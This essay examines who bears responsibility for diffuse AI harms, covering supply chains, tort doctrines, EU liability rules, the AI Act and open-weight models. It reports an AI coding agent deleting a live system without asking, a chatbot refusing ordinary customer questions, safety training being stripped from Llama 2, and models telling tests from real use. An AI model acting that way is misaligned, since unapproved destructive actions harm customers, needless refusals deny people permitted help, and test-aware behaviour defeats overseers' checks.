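Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to an incident at Amazon in December 2025. The company's AI coding tool, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows cloud customers their costs. Kiro deleted the live system without asking anyone, so that it could rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer had no way to interrupt the deletion. Amazon required two people to approve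 such changes by human engineers but had never extended the rule to AI agents.

Medsker and Virmani go too far when they call this a failure that no human could have prevented. Narrower permissions or an extended approval rule would probably have prevented it. But people had to make those decisions before the tool started work, and some were the company's to make. Asking a person to approve each action doesn't solve the problem unless they have enough information and time to judge it and the technical power to stop it. Without these, Medsker and Virmani argue, human approval mainly protects the company from blame.

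Ordinary users can end up in a similar position. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to reporting AI's energy use per query, which suggests that users should solve the problem by asking less or by not thanking the chatbot. They also criticise ChatGPT's notice telling users to check important information. One study found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of their answers, and such systems present errors as confidently as facts. Companion apps likewise remind users that they are not talking to a real person, while the companies keep design features that make this easy to forget.

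The comparison with the crumple zone is imperfect. Kiro's engineer took the blame for one event he or she had some part in. A chatbot user who feels guilty about data centres contributes a tiny share of the harm, which depends mostly on how companies build and power their models. Maitra and colleagues don't excuse every user, and they agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases AI had invented. A lawyer has a professional duty to check citations and can do so alone.

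They worry most that blaming individuals distracts people from political action. Their evidence is research on public debate about climate change, where stories about personal responsibility and about the system tend to compete for limited attention. Whether the same happens with AI is uncertain. Kahn's duty to organise partly avoids the conflict, because it requires individuals to take political action.

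### Responsibility along the supply chain

Several other companies may stand between a model's developer and its users. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that accountability has to reflect the whole supply chain, because each company may see little beyond its own suppliers and customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) traces the chain from cloud companies and data suppliers, through model developers and intermediaries, to the businesses that offer AI products to the public.

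When companies build products on another company's AI model, the result can be what has been called a "nobody's fault" environment. Suppose a developer updates its model and the update introduces a bias into another company's product. That company may not know about the change or be able to reverse it. When customers complain, it can blame the developer, who can reply that the company integrated the model badly. Either excuse may be honest, and without good records an outsider can't tell which is correct.

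Harm can also arise when the developer and the deployer both act reasonably. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. The developer has trained the model to refuse questions about dangerous products, so the chatbot turns away customers with ordinary questions about the cleaning chemicals and BB guns the shop sells. The developer's caution makes sense for a model that serves the general public, and the shop is entitled to sell its goods. The harm is small, but many shops using the same model would have the same problem.

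The shop that hears the complaints may be unable to correct their cause. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and they can offer non-negotiable contracts that disclaim responsibility. Switching to another developer can mean rebuilding the product and retraining staff.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm. *Recourse* stops it, *repair* corrects it, *reparation* compensates for it, and *prevention* reduces it before it happens. If a chatbot gives one customer wrong advice, all four are possible. For a diffuse harm, reparation is difficult because it is unclear who lost what, and repair may come too late if, for example, a generation of writers has already learned from stories with similar plots. Prevention is possible without a victim or a culprit, but it requires someone who can change many uses at once.

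### One policy for every user

The developer of a widely used model is an obvious candidate. The no-difference argument does not excuse the developer, who decides how the model responds to every request of a given kind. The developer could also train the model to suggest more varied plots, whereas a writer who asks for one doesn't know what the model has suggested to other writers.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the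 information is easy to find, so Claude can answer. Claude should be more cautious if they ask for detailed instructions for making such gases. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one person in a million would use the answer to harm others.

This exercise is about finding the right response when a few of the 1,000 people have bad intentions. When harm is diffuse, possibly none of them do. If all 1,000 are novelists who want a good plot, there is no dangerous request to refuse, and Claude would have to consider what happens when they all use its answers. Anthropic comes closer to this in its guidance on opinions. It notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so it asks Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid making their views more alike.

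Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible" for Claude. It says that operators, its term for the businesses and individuals who build on Claude, take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. This answers Bovens's question about who is accountable, but leaves open to whom Anthropic owes an explanation and what happens if the explanation is poor.

A developer might object that it can see the total effect of many uses without being able to control it. Anthropic says that it can see patterns across many interactions that no single conversation would reveal. But operators can change many of Claude's default behaviours within Anthropic's rules, and users can switch to a competitor. Suppose one developer handles 30% of all requests for plots and stops its model from suggesting the most common ones. If half of the affected writers get those plots from another model instead, the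 number of common plots in circulation falls by only 15%. A single developer has even less control when models from different companies behave alike, as they often did in the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues.

The objection is a good reason not to blame one developer for the whole harm. It is weaker against a forward-looking duty, which does not require anyone to guarantee the result. A developer that notices its users' stories becoming more alike can change its own model and publish its findings. Other developers could then check whether their models have the same effect. A handful of companies can also coordinate far more easily than millions of users, although they may need government permission or pressure.

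## What the law can assign and what it cannot

Developers may have a moral duty to watch for the combined effects of their models, but usually only the law can make them do so or make them pay for the harm. People usually seek compensation through tort law, the law of wrongful harm. A claimant must normally show that she suffered a loss the courts recognise, that the defendant acted wrongfully, most often through carelessness, and that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's act. Lawyers call the last requirement the *but-for test*.

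The test works well for most accidents, but it would clear all three polluters of the poisoned lake. Courts often avoid this result by asking a looser question, such as whether each act was a substantial factor in the harm. Someone who supplied half of a fatal amount would probably still be liable. But the looser question helps little when millions of people ask chatbots for plots, because no single request is a substantial factor in the loss of variety.

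### Doctrines that relax the test

*Joint and several liability* applies when several wrongdoers cause a single harm that can't be divided among them. The victim may collect the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. If three companies pollute a fishing ground and two go bankrupt, a fishing business can still collect its whole loss from the third. Many American states have limited this rule, and juries there often assign each defendant a percentage of the responsibility. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over a young woman's compulsive use of their platforms, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Joint and several liability doesn't cover people whose contributions to a harm were not wrongful.

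*Market-share liability* can apply when a plaintiff cannot prove which company made the product that harmed her. The California Supreme Court introduced it in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages, and some of the patients' daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Judith Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would owe a part of her loss equal to its market share, unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took.

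In an invented example, four companies with market shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% sell equally faulty apps that advise patients on drug doses. A patient loses $200,000 but can't prove which app she used. She sues the three largest companies, which owe her $100,000, $60,000 and $30,000. The remaining $10,000 goes unpaid. At least two of the companies that pay her did her no harm, but over 1,000 such patients, each of the three pays about as much as the harm it caused. The largest will have injured about 500 of them, at a total cost of $100 million, and it pays $100,000 to each of the 1,000, which is also $100 million.

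This reasoning assumes that the products are equally dangerous, and American courts have mostly refused to extend it beyond DES. Language models differ from one another more than pills made to the same formula do. A more basic difficulty is that with a diffuse harm, we may know every contributor and still find nobody whose product was faulty. In Sindell's case, one company's pills did injure her, and the court only didn't know which company's. Market share might be a fair way to divide the cost if, for example, a government charged developers a levy to support new writers, but that would take legislation.

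*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as the use of a river. It looks like the most promising doctrine for diffuse harms, because a state or city can sue on the public's behalf and ask the court to make the defendants pay to repair the harm. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of an order requiring paint companies to fund the removal of lead paint from homes, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a maker of opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control its product after selling it.

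A developer that promoted a model for hiring might be liable under the California court's reasoning if it knew that the model shut the same people out everywhere, but probably not if it did not know. Courts would probably also not recognise a public right to varied fiction.

### Recent rulings on AI

American courts have accepted new defendants more readily than new kinds of harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to bring a product liability claim against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge also let her sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided either claim.

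A second ruling that month is closer to the hiring case. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software firm Workday, and was rejected every time. A federal judge in California let him pursue an age-discrimination claim against Workday on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The claim treats the vendor as the employers' agent, so the court can examine its tools across many employers at once. But it still alleges discrimination, so people rejected everywhere by a vendor's tools for reasons unrelated to age, race, sex or disability would have no such claim.

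### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes software subject to much of the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues recommend. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that can still update its software may also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

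An injured person can often choose whom to sue. Suppose a European company's health app recommends a dangerous dose because the language model inside it is defective. The patient can sue the company that made the app and the developer of the model, as the maker of a component. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. Distributors are liable mainly when they fail to identify a supplier within a month of the patient's request.

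Each liable company may have to pay the full amount, and none can avoid this through its terms of service. This partly removes the barrier Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. Under the directive, the court also presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant records when the court requires it to. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it.

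These rules help when the cause of a harm is hard to prove, but not when every product is as safe as people may expect. They also cover only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the victim uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work at all. Lost money counts only if it results from one of these. According to *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. An applicant rejected by every employer would face the same problem, because she has lost wages, not health or property.

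Many claimants may have to wait to use the directive because it binds governments, which must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Until they do, an injured person generally can't rely on it against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by about August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had draft laws. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

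The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. In certain cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this had left and the case for a new attempt in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back. Such rules could cover losses that the product rules leave out, but the 2022 proposal would still have required somebody to be at fault.

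### Duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties in advance, and public authorities enforce them without a victim having to go to court. Its two main roles are the *provider*, who develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses a system under its own authority. The amended definitions, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobby writer who asks a chatbot for a plot therefore has no duties as a deployer, but a professional novelist might count as one.

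The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among them. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applications may therefore take on a provider's duties.

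The chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer could then have the duties without the information it needs to carry them out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that would make it harder for sellers to avoid the high-risk category. A disclaimer would not be enough if the seller's own materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

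Even full compliance might not reveal a hiring monoculture. Each of the pymetrics models could pass an assessment of its own accuracy and fairness while the same applicants were rejected by all of them. The Act also lets people ask a deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision about them. But an applicant rejected by ten employers could get a good explanation from each without learning why they all made the same decision.

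The duties for general-purpose models come closer to covering diffuse harms. The Act singles out models with *systemic risk*, which includes significant negative effects on society as a whole that can spread widely through products built on a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

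No individual victim is necessary here, but the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which excludes the much simpler pymetrics models. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice for these providers lists four risks they must always assess: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must look for other risks too, so a company could examine whether its model makes writing more uniform or contributes to the gradual loss of human influence, but much would depend on the company's own judgement. Incident reports would not help much either, because a slow change may never produce an incident to report.

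An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025, with a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images added on 2 December 2026 |
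| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Transparency rules, such as disclosing that a chatbot is an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, including recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

For the most advanced models, the European Commission can now demand information, require safety measures, order a recall or impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for a breach, so people who suffer a diffuse harm must rely on an authority to act or find a claim under another law.

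### Agents and the makers of their tools

The European Commission maintains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents count as AI systems but argue that the Act's roles do not cover everyone who shapes what an agent does. An agent relies on tools such as search engines, databases and payment services, often from other companies. The maker of such a tool is usually neither the model's provider nor the system's.

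An agent's provider and the toolmaker must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs, but only if the agent is high-risk and the tool isn't free and open-source. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these contracts will supply enough information even when they are required. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

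If thousands of shops let AI agents set their prices using the same price-comparison tool, and each agent raises prices whenever the tool shows that competitors have done so, customers may pay more everywhere even though no shop has made an agreement with another. The toolmaker might be the only company able to see the pattern, but the AI Act probably wouldn't require it to look for one. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. That body could then look for patterns across many companies, though the AI Office had only about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

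### Open-weight models

A company can usually change or switch off the systems that agents run on, but anyone can run or alter a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights. Before release, the developer can test the model, remove dangerous material from its training data, or decide not to publish it. Afterwards, it can't monitor private copies, force their owners to install an update, or get the copies back.

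Safeguards may not last either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Filtering the training data can work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model trained without certain biological information resisted extensive attempts to teach it that information later, although it could still use the information when a prompt included it.

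A developer can foresee broad types of misuse without knowing who will commit them, but tests before release are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed. Missing one matters more with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model after discovering the mistake. Diffuse harms are even harder to foresee. The developer of a hosted chatbot can search its records for signs that users' stories are becoming more alike, but a developer whose model runs on other people's computers has no such records.

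The EU AI Act frees providers of open models from some documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model and the provider does not charge for it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A person who removes the safeguards with little compute falls far below that threshold, and the original developer can no longer restore them.

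The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its supply is not part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify. If another company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company is liable for the model's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a model and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A claimant could still argue that the original model was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove, but courts have yet to decide this question. If the original was defective, its manufacturer's liability under the directive is not reduced because a third party contributed to the damage.

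The moral case for holding developers responsible starts with their choice to publish. A developer who knowingly gives up control can't later use the lack of it as a complete excuse, any more than the inventor who releases an unpredictable robot can. The developer is also sometimes the only party able to prevent a harm at reasonable cost. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that limiting some dangerous outputs in the model itself is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to add its own safeguards.

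People who misuse a model make their own decisions, and blaming the developer for all of them would treat publishing a model as taking part in its misuse. Under the law, a stranger's deliberate act often relieves the first person of responsibility for the resulting harm, but this is less likely when the risk of such an act is what made the first person's conduct careless. Developers can also reasonably estimate a release's effect by asking how much harm it adds, given what people can already do with search engines and other models. But if every developer excuses a release because someone else would have published a similar model, they are using the excuse that Thompson rejects.

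Strict liability for all downstream use could also worsen another diffuse harm, the loss of variety. If only a few large companies could bear the risk of releasing a model, more employers and writers would depend on the same hosted systems. Open weights let organisations adapt a model to their own needs and let outside researchers examine it, but they add little variety if everyone downloads the same popular model and leaves it unchanged.

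Holding developers responsible for how carefully they decide to release a model is easier to justify than holding them responsible for everything people later do with it. A court or regulator can ask what tests the developer ran, what dangerous material it left in the training data and which warnings it ignored. To address effects that appear only across many users, the developer could fund independent studies of how people use copies of the model and correct the next version, but the earlier version would remain in circulation.
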